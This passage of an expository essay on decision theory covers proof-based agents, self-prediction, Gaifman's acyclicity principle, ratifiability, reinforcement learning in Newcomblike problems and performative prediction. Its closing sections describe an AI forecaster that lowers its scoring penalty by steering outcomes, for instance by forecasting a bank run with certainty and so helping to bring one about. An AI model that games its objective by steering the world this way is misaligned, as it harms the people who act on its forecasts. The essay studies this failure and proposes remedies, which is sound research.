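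Critch presents the result as a challenge to causal decision theory. If two of these programs run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment, neither output causally affects the other, so each program would seem to gain by printing "defect" while the other prints "cooperate". But no program can get that outcome against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The challenge applies to a program that reasons about its choice while it is running, after its opponent has read its code, but not to the person who submits the program, whose choice does have a causal effect on the opponent.

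## Probabilities for one's own choices

If provable implication is the wrong account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, conditional probability is the obvious replacement. EDT needs Pr(s | a) for every act a, including those the agent will not perform. The usual definition is

Pr(s | a) = Pr(s and a) / Pr(a)

Standard probability theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. A deterministic agent's act is a logical consequence of its source code and input. A logically omniscient agent that knows both is certain of its act before choosing, and gives every other act a probability of zero. Conditioning on any of those other acts means dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. In the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, an agent that is certain of taking the five has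 no conditional probability for the payoff of taking the ten. The probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof is to fill this gap with an arbitrary number, such as a payoff of 0 for the ten, which none of the agent's other beliefs would contradict.

One repair is to make the agent act at random with some small probability ε. Every act then has a positive probability, and the agent can work out that taking the ten brings ten dollars. But these conditional probabilities describe what happens when the agent acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it chooses the act.

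The dilemma between copies shows the difference. Suppose that each copy has its own random device, which overrides its code 2% of the time and picks either act with equal probability. The agent knows its own code, so it knows what both copies do when their devices don't override it. If the code makes them cooperate, the other copy cooperates with probability 0.99. The agent's own act tells it only about its own device, so this probability is the same whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 9.9 and defecting 10.9. If the code makes them defect, defecting is again worth exactly 1 more. An EDT agent of this kind therefore defects against its own copy, just as a CDT agent does. If the two copies shared one device, cooperating would be worth 10 and defecting 1, and the agent would cooperate. It seems wrong that the choice should depend so much on whether the copies share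 a device. Random acts can also do harm, and an agent has good reason never to try some of them.

An agent that is not logically omniscient can be unsure what it will do until it finishes deliberating, as people usually are. While it is unsure, it can condition on each act it is considering without dividing by zero, but it is not obvious that an agent should assign probabilities to its own acts at all.

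### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of this view from a strong one. On the weak version, she gives no option a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, she gives the options no probabilities at all. Other people may still forecast what she will do, and Levi allows her to forecast her own later choices.

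Spohn's argument treats a person's probability for an event as the rate at which she would bet on it. Suppose she slightly prefers B to A, but an extra gain of more than 4 would make her prefer A. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 yields a net gain of 5, so she should buy it and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 yields a net gain of only 2, so she should refuse it and do B. The ratio of price to prize is two thirds for both bets, yet she accepts one and refuses the other. The ratio therefore does not determine whether she bets, and she has no betting rate for A. Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes she is certain to do A once she has bet on it. That is a confident prediction of her own choice, which even the weak version rules out.

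Levi instead argues from betting rates. Suppose a woman prefers a to b, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she does a. She can buy the bet at any price up to $10 and lose nothing by doing a, so her betting rate for a is 1. If her probability equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will do a, and on the weak version b is no longer an option for her. The only options left are the ones she should choose anyway, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by giving up probabilities for one's own choices.

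Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do a *and* bet on it does not make her willing to bet on it. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the woman has no such doubt because she controls both parts of the combination. If she did not control whether she does a, she would not be deliberating about it. Levi seems right about the case he describes, but his reply does not refute Rabinowicz's more modest conclusion that betting rates are a poor measure of belief when the offer of a bet changes what the person will do.

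Levi calls probabilities for one's own options a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he does not claim that having them is incoherent. Rabinowicz suggests some uses for them. A person can spend less time on options that she is unlikely to take. If she had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, she still has that evidence and needs some justification for discarding it. And in some problems, noticing that one is inclined towards an act changes how good the act looks.

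Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis and argues that gaps in a person's probabilities for their own choices would create many others. In one of his examples, a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for his wife's worrying, or for anything else that depends on his choice. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Suppose that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident, but there is no other figure to give. Liu and Price think that part of the dispute is about what to call a "credence". Their comparison makes the gaps seem less serious, but doesn't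 show that a deliberating agent must have them, since Marple could still use the old figure to decide whether to take precautions against the butler.

Levi's thesis would also disqualify many statements of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that someone describes the predictor's reliability as the probability of a choice given the prediction. EDT needs the probability of the prediction given the choice, and to get from one to the other the agent must have a probability for each prediction. She then has a probability for each choice too. If the predictor is 99% reliable in both directions, let p be the probability of one-boxing and q the probability that the predictor expects it:

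p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)

q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p)

The only solution is p = q = 1/2. An agent who accepts both figures must therefore also accept that she is equally likely to take one box or two, which the problem was not meant to imply. Neal's version avoids this by giving the predictor's accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both, without saying how many there are of each, and EDT needs nothing more. As Rabinowicz notes, an evidential theory can have probabilities for consequences given acts without having probabilities for the acts, if it does not define the conditional probabilities as ratios of unconditional ones. This would also remove the division by zero, but a logically omniscient agent would still need some source for the conditional probabilities.

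James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks that an agent's beliefs about her own acts are unlike her other beliefs. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. In that sense, she is free to believe what she wants about what she will do. But not every belief about what one will do is like this. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a brain chip that lets scientists control her thoughts. They tell her they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can predict the walk without having decided on it. Her evidence is about the scientists, whereas someone who decides to go for a walk relies on her reasons for going.

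### Gaifman's paradoxes and the acyclicity principle

In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), the logician Haim Gaifman reaches Levi's and Spohn's conclusion by a different argument. He compares certain choices with the Liar, the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false.

In the *Irrational Man* paradox, Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take the left box or both. Mr. Z, whom Adam trusts completely, adds that he will pay a $100 bonus if Adam acts irrationally. Taking only the left box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing that for the bonus. But taking one box to get $110 would be rational, so it would not earn the bonus. The same problem arises if he takes both boxes as the "irrational" choice, so whichever he chooses in the hope of the bonus, he will wish he had chosen the other.

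Gaifman's solution is that the offer gives Adam no goal he can pursue, so he should leave it out of his deliberation and take the $20. The paradox could then recur, because if taking both boxes is now the only rational choice, taking one would be irrational and would seem to earn $110. Adam avoids this only if he keeps the offer out of his reasoning at this stage too. The offer still has meaning for other people. If Adam took one box on a whim, believing that it was the worse choice, Mr. Z would owe him $100. Adam cannot set out to get the money this way, because doing so would make the choice rational.

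In a companion puzzle, Adam gets a bonus for acting *rationally*. He takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. But the bonus gives him no further reason to take both. If the second box were locked, he should not pay a locksmith $11 to open it, because spending $11 to get $10 would be irrational and he would lose the bonus.

The paradox of Cassandra involves a more ordinary forecast. Clive asks Eve for a loan and promises to repay it with interest. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting how people behave, warns Eve that Clive is unlikely to keep his promise. She then predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Gaifman supplies the following numbers:

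| | Clive repays with interest | Clive repays without interest | The money is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for Eve | 13 | 7 | −16 |
| Eve's own probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cassandra's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Not lending has a utility of 0. Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 on Eve's own probabilities and −3.3 on Cassandra's. If Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8, the expected utility of lending is 0.2 × 8.9 − 0.8 × 3.3 = −0.86, so she should refuse. But if she refuses, Cassandra's second prediction is wrong and Cassandra's record is worse. If the weight then falls to 0.7, the expected utility of lending is 0.3 × 8.9 − 0.7 × 3.3 = 0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction is right, the weight rises above 0.8, and she should refuse.

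Gaifman holds that Eve cannot use Cassandra's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to assess Cassandra. The second prediction will count towards Cassandra's record later, but Eve cannot use it in this decision, so she refuses the loan. This seems right, because proving Cassandra wrong about Eve does not change what Cassandra knows about Clive.

These cases lead to the *acyclicity principle*, under which a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not, in any essential way, to her choosing it. Gaifman makes one exception, for reasons that concern what somebody else will learn from the choice. For example, a man may go to the airport to meet a friend so that she will know he chose to come. The principle also allows some uses of a forecast. If someone has decided what she wants and is slowly working out which option provides it, a friend who calculates faster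 can tell her which one she will choose, and she can accept this as the answer to her own calculation. A person who decides by tossing a coin can likewise assign a probability to the result, because on Gaifman's view her choice was to toss the coin.

For probabilities, the principle becomes a requirement of independence. Gaifman calls an event *given* if the agent judges that her choice has no bearing on it. Choices and given events must be probabilistically independent. To see why, let X be a choice and Y any event. Split X into the part where Y happens and the part where it doesn't:

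Pr(X) = Pr(X and Y) + Pr(X and not-Y)

The first term is Pr(Y | X) × Pr(X), which is at most Pr(Y | X). The second is at most Pr(not-Y), or 1 − Pr(Y). So

Pr(X) ≤ 1 − (Pr(Y) − Pr(Y | X))

The same argument applied to not-X gives 1 − Pr(X) ≤ 1 − (Pr(Y) − Pr(Y | not-X)). Rearranging this and putting the two results together,

Pr(Y) − Pr(Y | not-X) ≤ Pr(X) ≤ 1 − (Pr(Y) − Pr(Y | X))

Let X be one-boxing and Y the presence of the million, with a predictor that is 99% accurate. If the agent is 90% confident that the million is there, the lower bound on Pr(X) is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. Her opinion about the million therefore commits her to being at least 89% confident that she will take one box, even if she thinks she has no opinion about what she will do. Rabinowicz gives an exact formula for Pr(X), which divides the lower bound by Pr(Y | X) − Pr(Y | not-X) and yields about 0.91 here. If X and Y are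 independent, the bounds are 0 and 1 and do not constrain Pr(X).

If an agent has a probability for Y and treats her choice as evidence about Y, the bound shows that she cannot avoid forecasting her own choice merely by refusing to. It does not show that such forecasts are harmful. An evidentialist could also leave Pr(Y) undefined, since EDT doesn't use it, although it is odd to be unable to say how likely a box on the table is to contain money.

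### Similar players and a predictor

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the principle rules out two well-known arguments for cooperating. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that two rational players in identical positions must make the same choice, so each should cooperate. The other argument reaches the same conclusion for twins, because they are likely to reason alike. In both arguments, a player infers what the other will do from her own choice. Gaifman points out that continuing either argument undermines it. If the reasoning shows that the other player will cooperate, the first player can get 11 instead of 10 by defecting, so she should defect.

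Gaifman accepts a third argument, that if some fact other than the players' reasons makes them likely to choose alike, their choices are not independent and cooperating has the higher expected utility. But he denies that similarity is such a fact. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land heads equally often in the long run, yet we learn nothing about how one landed by seeing the other. He calculates that Lewis's threshold of 0.5005 requires a correlation of 0.001 between the players' choices, and that the threshold of 0.55 for the payoffs used here requires a correlation of 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.001 would need very strong evidence, because it would mean that something passed between the players or affected them both.

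This is a good objection to Lewis's example of an ordinary fellow prisoner, but it doesn't apply to exact copies of a program. The coins are independent because separate causes determine how each one lands. Two deterministic programs with the same code and input must return the same output, and anyone can check that the code is the same without considering anybody's reasons. Identical code therefore seems to be the kind of fact that Gaifman's third argument requires.

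Gaifman takes one box in Newcomb's problem, although a principle that makes choices independent of past events might seem to recommend taking both. He thinks the perfect predictor is a distraction, since it offers the player a prediction of her choice as a reason for choosing. He considers instead a player who has no theory about how the money gets into the box, but who has seen many rounds, her own and other people's, in which those who took one box nearly always found the money and those who took both nearly always didn't. If she judges that her choice has no bearing on the contents of the box, the principle requires her to treat them as independent, and she should take both boxes. But Gaifman doubts that she can honestly say this after seeing so much evidence against it. He concludes that the contents are not a given event, even though they are in the past.

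Lewis answered the taunt that two-boxers end up poor by saying that the game discriminates against rational people. Gaifman finds this unconvincing, because a two-boxer could stop losing by taking one box in the next round. He compares Lewis to someone who sees a coin land tails in 90 out of 100 tosses and keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. The comparison fits someone who ignores the evidence, but a two-boxer can agree that the next one-boxer will probably find a million and still deny that taking one box would put it there. So the acyclicity principle leaves Newcomb's problem unsettled and shifts the dispute to which events count as given. Gaifman answers that question by appealing to what it is to be an agent.

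Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that there is no right choice, because the problem is a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma against oneself. To work out what the predictor did, the player has to consider the predictor's forecast of her present deliberation, which includes her thoughts about the forecast, and so on. This regress arises for a player who tries to deduce the contents of the box, but not for one who relies on the predictor's record. The world program for Newcomb's problem also returns a definite payoff for each choice.

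A later counterexample to Gaifman's principle turns the ancient Crocodile Paradox into a game. In the paradox, a crocodile has stolen a child and promises to return it if and only if the parent correctly predicts what the crocodile will do. The parent predicts that it will keep the child. If it keeps the child, the prediction is correct and it must give the child back, but if it gives the child back, the prediction is wrong. Choosing the game's Nash equilibrium satisfies both Spohn's and Gaifman's principles, but the choice still refers to itself in the way the principles should prevent, which leaves the player without a rational choice. A player's choice may re-enter her reasoning through the other player's response, in which case checking only her own reasons for loops is not enough.

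### Death in Damascus and ratifiable choices

A choice can also undermine itself without any mention of rationality or of a forecaster's record. In *Death in Damascus*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory, a man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city, by predicting where the man will be. Suppose that surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the predictor is almost perfect, the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo is about the same as his probability p of going there himself. CDT then gives

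U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − p)

U(Damascus) = 10p

If he is 90% sure that he will flee, fleeing is worth 1 and staying is worth 9, so he has a strong reason to stay. As he becomes surer that he will stay, staying loses value and fleeing gains it. The two are equal only at p = 1/2, where both are worth 5. EDT avoids this problem because the values it assigns do not depend on p. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, it assigns each city a value of 0.1 and is indifferent.

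Decision theorists call an act *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is certain of choosing it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes U(B || A) for the value the agent expects to give B after irrevocably deciding on A. A is ratifiable if U(A || A) is at least as great as U(B || A) for every alternative B. In the Death in Damascus problem, neither city is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, a person who is sure of taking one box values that act at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. A person who is sure of taking both values that at $11,000 and taking one at $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Ratifiability measures how stable a choice is, and a stable choice can leave the agent much poorer.

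Joyce discusses Andy Egan's example *Murder Lesion*, in which the instability comes from a medical condition. Shooting a bad king is worth 10 if the shot hits and −10 if it misses, and refraining is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Before deliberating, the would-be assassin's probability of having the lesion is 0.3, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of people who shoot have the lesion, so once he is sure that he will shoot, shooting is worth −5. Only 12.5% of people who refrain have it, so if he is sure that he will refrain, shooting is worth 7.5.

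Egan thinks that CDT recommends shooting, based on the initial value of 4, and that only refraining is rational. Joyce denies both claims. On his view, CDT tells an agent how to *evaluate* acts given her present beliefs. She should act on that evaluation only once her beliefs include all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, including her own inclination. Joyce thus gives probabilities for one's own acts the role that Spohn denied them.

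Joyce uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation from 1990, in which the agent repeatedly raises the probability of acts that are better than average by her present lights and lowers the probability of those that are worse. One version of the rule is

new Pr(a) = old Pr(a) × U(a) / (average U, weighted by the old probabilities)

An uneven version of Death in Damascus shows how this works. Let meeting Death in Aleppo be worth 5 instead of 0, so that U(Aleppo) = 10 − 5p and U(Damascus) is still 10p. A man who starts out undecided proceeds as follows:

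| Step | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 7.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 6.82 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 0.652 | 6.74 | 6.52 |
| Equilibrium | 0.667 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

At equilibrium, the agent changes nothing by thinking further about his own inclination. Joyce holds that he may then rationally choose any act that still has positive probability, and that the final probabilities measure how strongly he is drawn to each act.

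In Murder Lesion, the assassin reaches equilibrium when his probability of having the lesion is one half. His probability of shooting is then 0.6 if he gets there by keeping fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, and 0.4 if he keeps fixed how the lesion affects people's behaviour. Joyce prefers the second method but says that he has no principled argument against the first. Either way the assassin may shoot, which will not satisfy anyone who shares Egan's view that he plainly shouldn't. Letting a coin decide doesn't help him either, because the result would give him no evidence about the lesion and the value of the mixture lies between the values of the two acts.

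A more general defect is that, at equilibrium, CDT can be indifferent between options with very different average payoffs. If Death predicts the man's actual choice with 99% accuracy, people who go to Aleppo get about 5 on average and people who stay in Damascus get 0.1. At equilibrium, CDT still values both cities at 6.67 and lets him go to either, so it is hard to see what he gains by deliberating to that point.

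### Reinforcement learning when the environment depends on the policy

Some machines reach such equilibria by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward for each act in each state and usually take the act with the highest estimate. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the act. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, it can also depend directly on the learner's policy, which may assign probabilities to acts.

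Their main example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses each morning at random between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving might well do better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But if the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of it, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the randomized experiment suggested.

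In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p that the learner's policy gives to one-boxing. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the other box holds 5. The expected rewards are

one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

the whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The learner finds that taking both boxes yields a reward 5 higher than taking one, whatever its current policy. But the policy's average reward rises with p, from 5 if the learner always takes both boxes to 10 if it always takes one.

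Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every act the policy selects has the highest expected reward given that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually almost always takes the act it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the policy were not ratifiable, the learner would eventually rate a better act higher and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can settle only on the policy that gives a reward of 5. Several standard learning rules satisfy the accuracy assumption if the reward varies continuously with the policy, the learner keeps exploring and its learning rates are suitable.

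If the learner can stop exploring, the result is weaker. All the acts it continues to take must be equally good, but an act it has stopped trying may be better. Any policy that always takes the same act, such as always one-boxing, meets this condition. So a learner might keep taking one box only because it never found out what two-boxing pays.

Ratifiable policies can be optimal. When a learner plays against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria of the game. If two such players get 2 each when both choose a, 1 each when both choose b, and nothing otherwise, the ratifiable policies are to always choose a, to always choose b, and to choose a one third of the time. Always choosing a is the best possible policy, and choosing it one third of the time is the worst of the three, with an average payoff of 2/3. In the uneven version of Death in Damascus,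 the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which is also the optimal policy. Mixing helps here because the predictor responds to the probabilities and cannot foresee the random choice.

Bell and colleagues also prove, with a fixed-point theorem, that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The learner may still fail to reach one. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the act it rates highest, except in a small and shrinking share of trials, when it acts at random. It can never mix its acts equally, so in the original Death in Damascus it never settles. It nearly always makes a predictable choice and earns almost nothing, whereas mixing equally would earn 5. A *softmax* learner gives higher probability to acts it rates higher, and gradually strengthens this preference. In simulations of the uneven version, it reliably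 found the right mixture if it did so slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-act problem where the only ratifiable policy is to mix the acts equally, and a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles in this problem.

The long-run frequency of each act may settle even if the policy never does. For epsilon-greedy learners in problems with a single state, Bell and colleagues prove that every act with a positive long-run frequency must then have the same expected reward when the learner always takes that act. If there is more than one such act, then for each of them, some other act must do at least as well while the learner keeps taking it, since otherwise the learner would never switch. In some problems the frequencies don't seem to settle either. In a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent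 that copied the learner's probabilities, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, the simulated learners switched between acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this continues forever but have no proof.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested ordinary learners on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and found that they learned to maximize expected utility as EDT calculates it. This seems to contradict the later result for Newcomb's problem, probably because the predictors differ. Bell and colleagues note that if a predictor foresees each individual act with fixed accuracy, reward depends only on the act, as in an ordinary problem. A learner that tries one-boxing at random then usually finds the box full, and learns to take one box. If the predictor knows only the policy, a habitual two-boxer that tries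 one-boxing at random usually finds the box empty. Copies that share a random device differ from copies that don't in the same way. Bell and colleagues consider their version, in which the predictor knows only the policy, more realistic for AI systems, because others may know a system's source code without knowing its random numbers.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, let the environment simulate the learner and respond to what the learner would have done in other circumstances. They propose measuring how well a learner takes its own behaviour into account by its average performance across many such environments.

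Another response is to have the learner estimate the value of whole policies. In Newcomb's problem it would then try to maximize 5 + 5p and so take one box. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but leave open how practical it is. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small learner that evaluates policies. It considers a set of hypotheses, does not always assign probabilities to them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. It found the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem, but the worst-case rule may matter little there, because any learner that correctly scored whole policies would do the same. The program handles only problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes, where the number of policies to compare is still manageable.

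## Predictions that depend on themselves

Bell and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists when rewards vary continuously with the policy. Economists had used the same kind of argument in 1954 on the simpler question of whether a forecast can be right when people hear it and react to it.

Let p be the announced probability of an event, and let f(p) be the event's actual chance once people have heard the announcement. The forecast is correct if p = f(p), so a correct forecast is a *fixed point* of f.

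### When a public forecast can come true

If f is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, at least one correct forecast exists. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because a chance cannot be negative, and at most 0 at p = 1, because a chance cannot exceed 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, f(p) = p, so the forecast is correct.

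Now suppose that the event is certain if p is below 0.5 and impossible otherwise. No forecast is then correct, because the curve drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5 without meeting the diagonal. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example of this kind, in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half, and distancing prevents the outbreak. If instead f(p) = p, as with the woman who does whatever she reads, every forecast is correct.

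Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the debate to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast published with authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied with an argument about prices. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Both arguments relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about the diagonal to any number of variables.

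The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know f, including how far people will believe the forecast. The paper's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most people to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do the same as everyone else, like depositors in a bank run. People revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible.

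Continuity is also a restrictive assumption. Voters come in whole numbers, so an election result changes in jumps as the forecast changes, and there may be no forecast that equals the result it produces. This matters little if voters change their minds at different points, because some forecast is then wrong by at most one vote. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious failure in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

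A forecaster can randomise when a jump in people's response leaves no fixed point. If the event happens only when the forecast is below 0.5, she can toss a fair coin and announce either 0.499 or 0.501. Her forecasts average 0.5, and the event happens half the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a program can efficiently learn to make randomised forecasts that pass any given finite set of tests, however abruptly people respond, if the tests vary continuously with the forecast. This is a weaker kind of correctness than a fixed point, because the event still happens every time she announces 0.499.

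### Scoring a forecast that changes the odds

Even if a correct forecast exists and the forecaster knows it, she needs a reason to announce it. A *scoring rule* rewards or penalises her according to her forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if she can expect to do best by reporting her true belief, assuming that the report does not affect the event. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. A standard example is squared error, a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the forecast does affect the event, the expected penalty is

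L(p) = f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = (p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is one half. Ordinarily the forecaster cannot change the second term, so she minimises the penalty by making the first term zero. Here she can also reduce the second term by announcing a forecast that makes the event easier to predict.

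Suppose that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, as might happen if warnings of a traffic jam persuade some drivers to stay at home. The only correct forecast solves p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625. Substituting f into the formula for the penalty gives

L(p) = 2.2p² − 2.4p + 0.9

This is lowest at p = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545, where the true chance is about 0.573.

| Forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
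|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0 | 0.2461 | 0.2461 |
| 0.5455 | 0.5727 | 0.0007 | 0.2447 | 0.2455 |

Lowering the forecast slightly from 0.5625 moves the true chance away from one half, which makes the event more predictable. For a small reduction d, unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to d, while inaccuracy rises only in proportion to d², so a small enough understatement always benefits the forecaster.

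Setting the slope of L to zero gives a condition for any best forecast strictly between 0 and 1, where f′(p) is the slope of f:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − 1/2)

The best forecast can therefore be correct only if it is exactly one half or if f is flat at that point. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for every smooth, strictly proper rule. If one draws f at random from a suitable range of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast away from the extremes is both correct and best for the forecaster. The best forecast can be incorrect even if f has a single fixed point and damps every change in the forecast.

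The misstatement is tiny in the traffic example, but it can be large. Let f(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p, so that the forecast encourages the event. The correct forecast is 0.7, with an expected penalty of 0.21. The expected penalty simplifies to 0.35 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by announcing that the event is certain, although its chance is then only 85%.

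Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. They give the chance of a run as

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The correct forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With squared error, the expected penalty is 0.09 for the first and last and 0.24 for the middle one. But forecasting a run with certainty makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected penalty of only 0.054, the lowest available. An AI that only minimised this penalty would help to bring down the bank, although it could have correctly announced that a run was unlikely. It can lower the penalty in both of the ways that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish: *learning*, which fits a forecast to the world as it is, and *steering*, which moves the world to where forecasting is easier.

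To see how large such errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly chosen linear functions to set the true probabilities based on the forecast. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. This is substantial, though randomly chosen responses may not resemble those of real readers or drivers.

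A correct forecast can also have the worst possible score, as Perdomo proves. If f(p) = p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct but has a penalty of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are equally correct and have no penalty. The extremes score better only because they leave no uncertainty about the event, regardless of whether the event is desirable.

### Remedies

One remedy is a rule that penalizes small inaccuracies heavily compared with what the forecaster can gain by steering. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on how steep f can be, Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to the chance it produces. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation when there are two outcomes, and proposed a simple class of rules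 that doesn't. The stakes under the exponential rules vary enormously. They might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. If f has several fixed points, the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

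It seems more promising to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence on the outcome. One way is to hold fixed the probability that the last forecast produced and choose the next forecast to score best against it. With a strictly proper scoring rule, each new forecast is then f applied to the previous one. In the traffic example, forecasts starting at 0.5 go to 0.6, 0.54, 0.576, 0.554 and so on, approaching 0.5625. In the bank example, they fall towards 0.1 from a start of 0.5 and rise towards 0.9 from a start of 0.7. The starting point therefore determines which fixed point the forecasts approach, regardless of which scores better. The method can fail if f is too steep. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, forecasts starting at 0.2 alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market comes close to a fixed point if each trader is too small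 to move the price much.

Boeken and colleagues favour *conditional* forecasts, which give the chance of the event for each way people might respond. In their outbreak example, the forecaster announces that the chance of an outbreak is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both figures are correct whatever the policymakers do, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through their decision.

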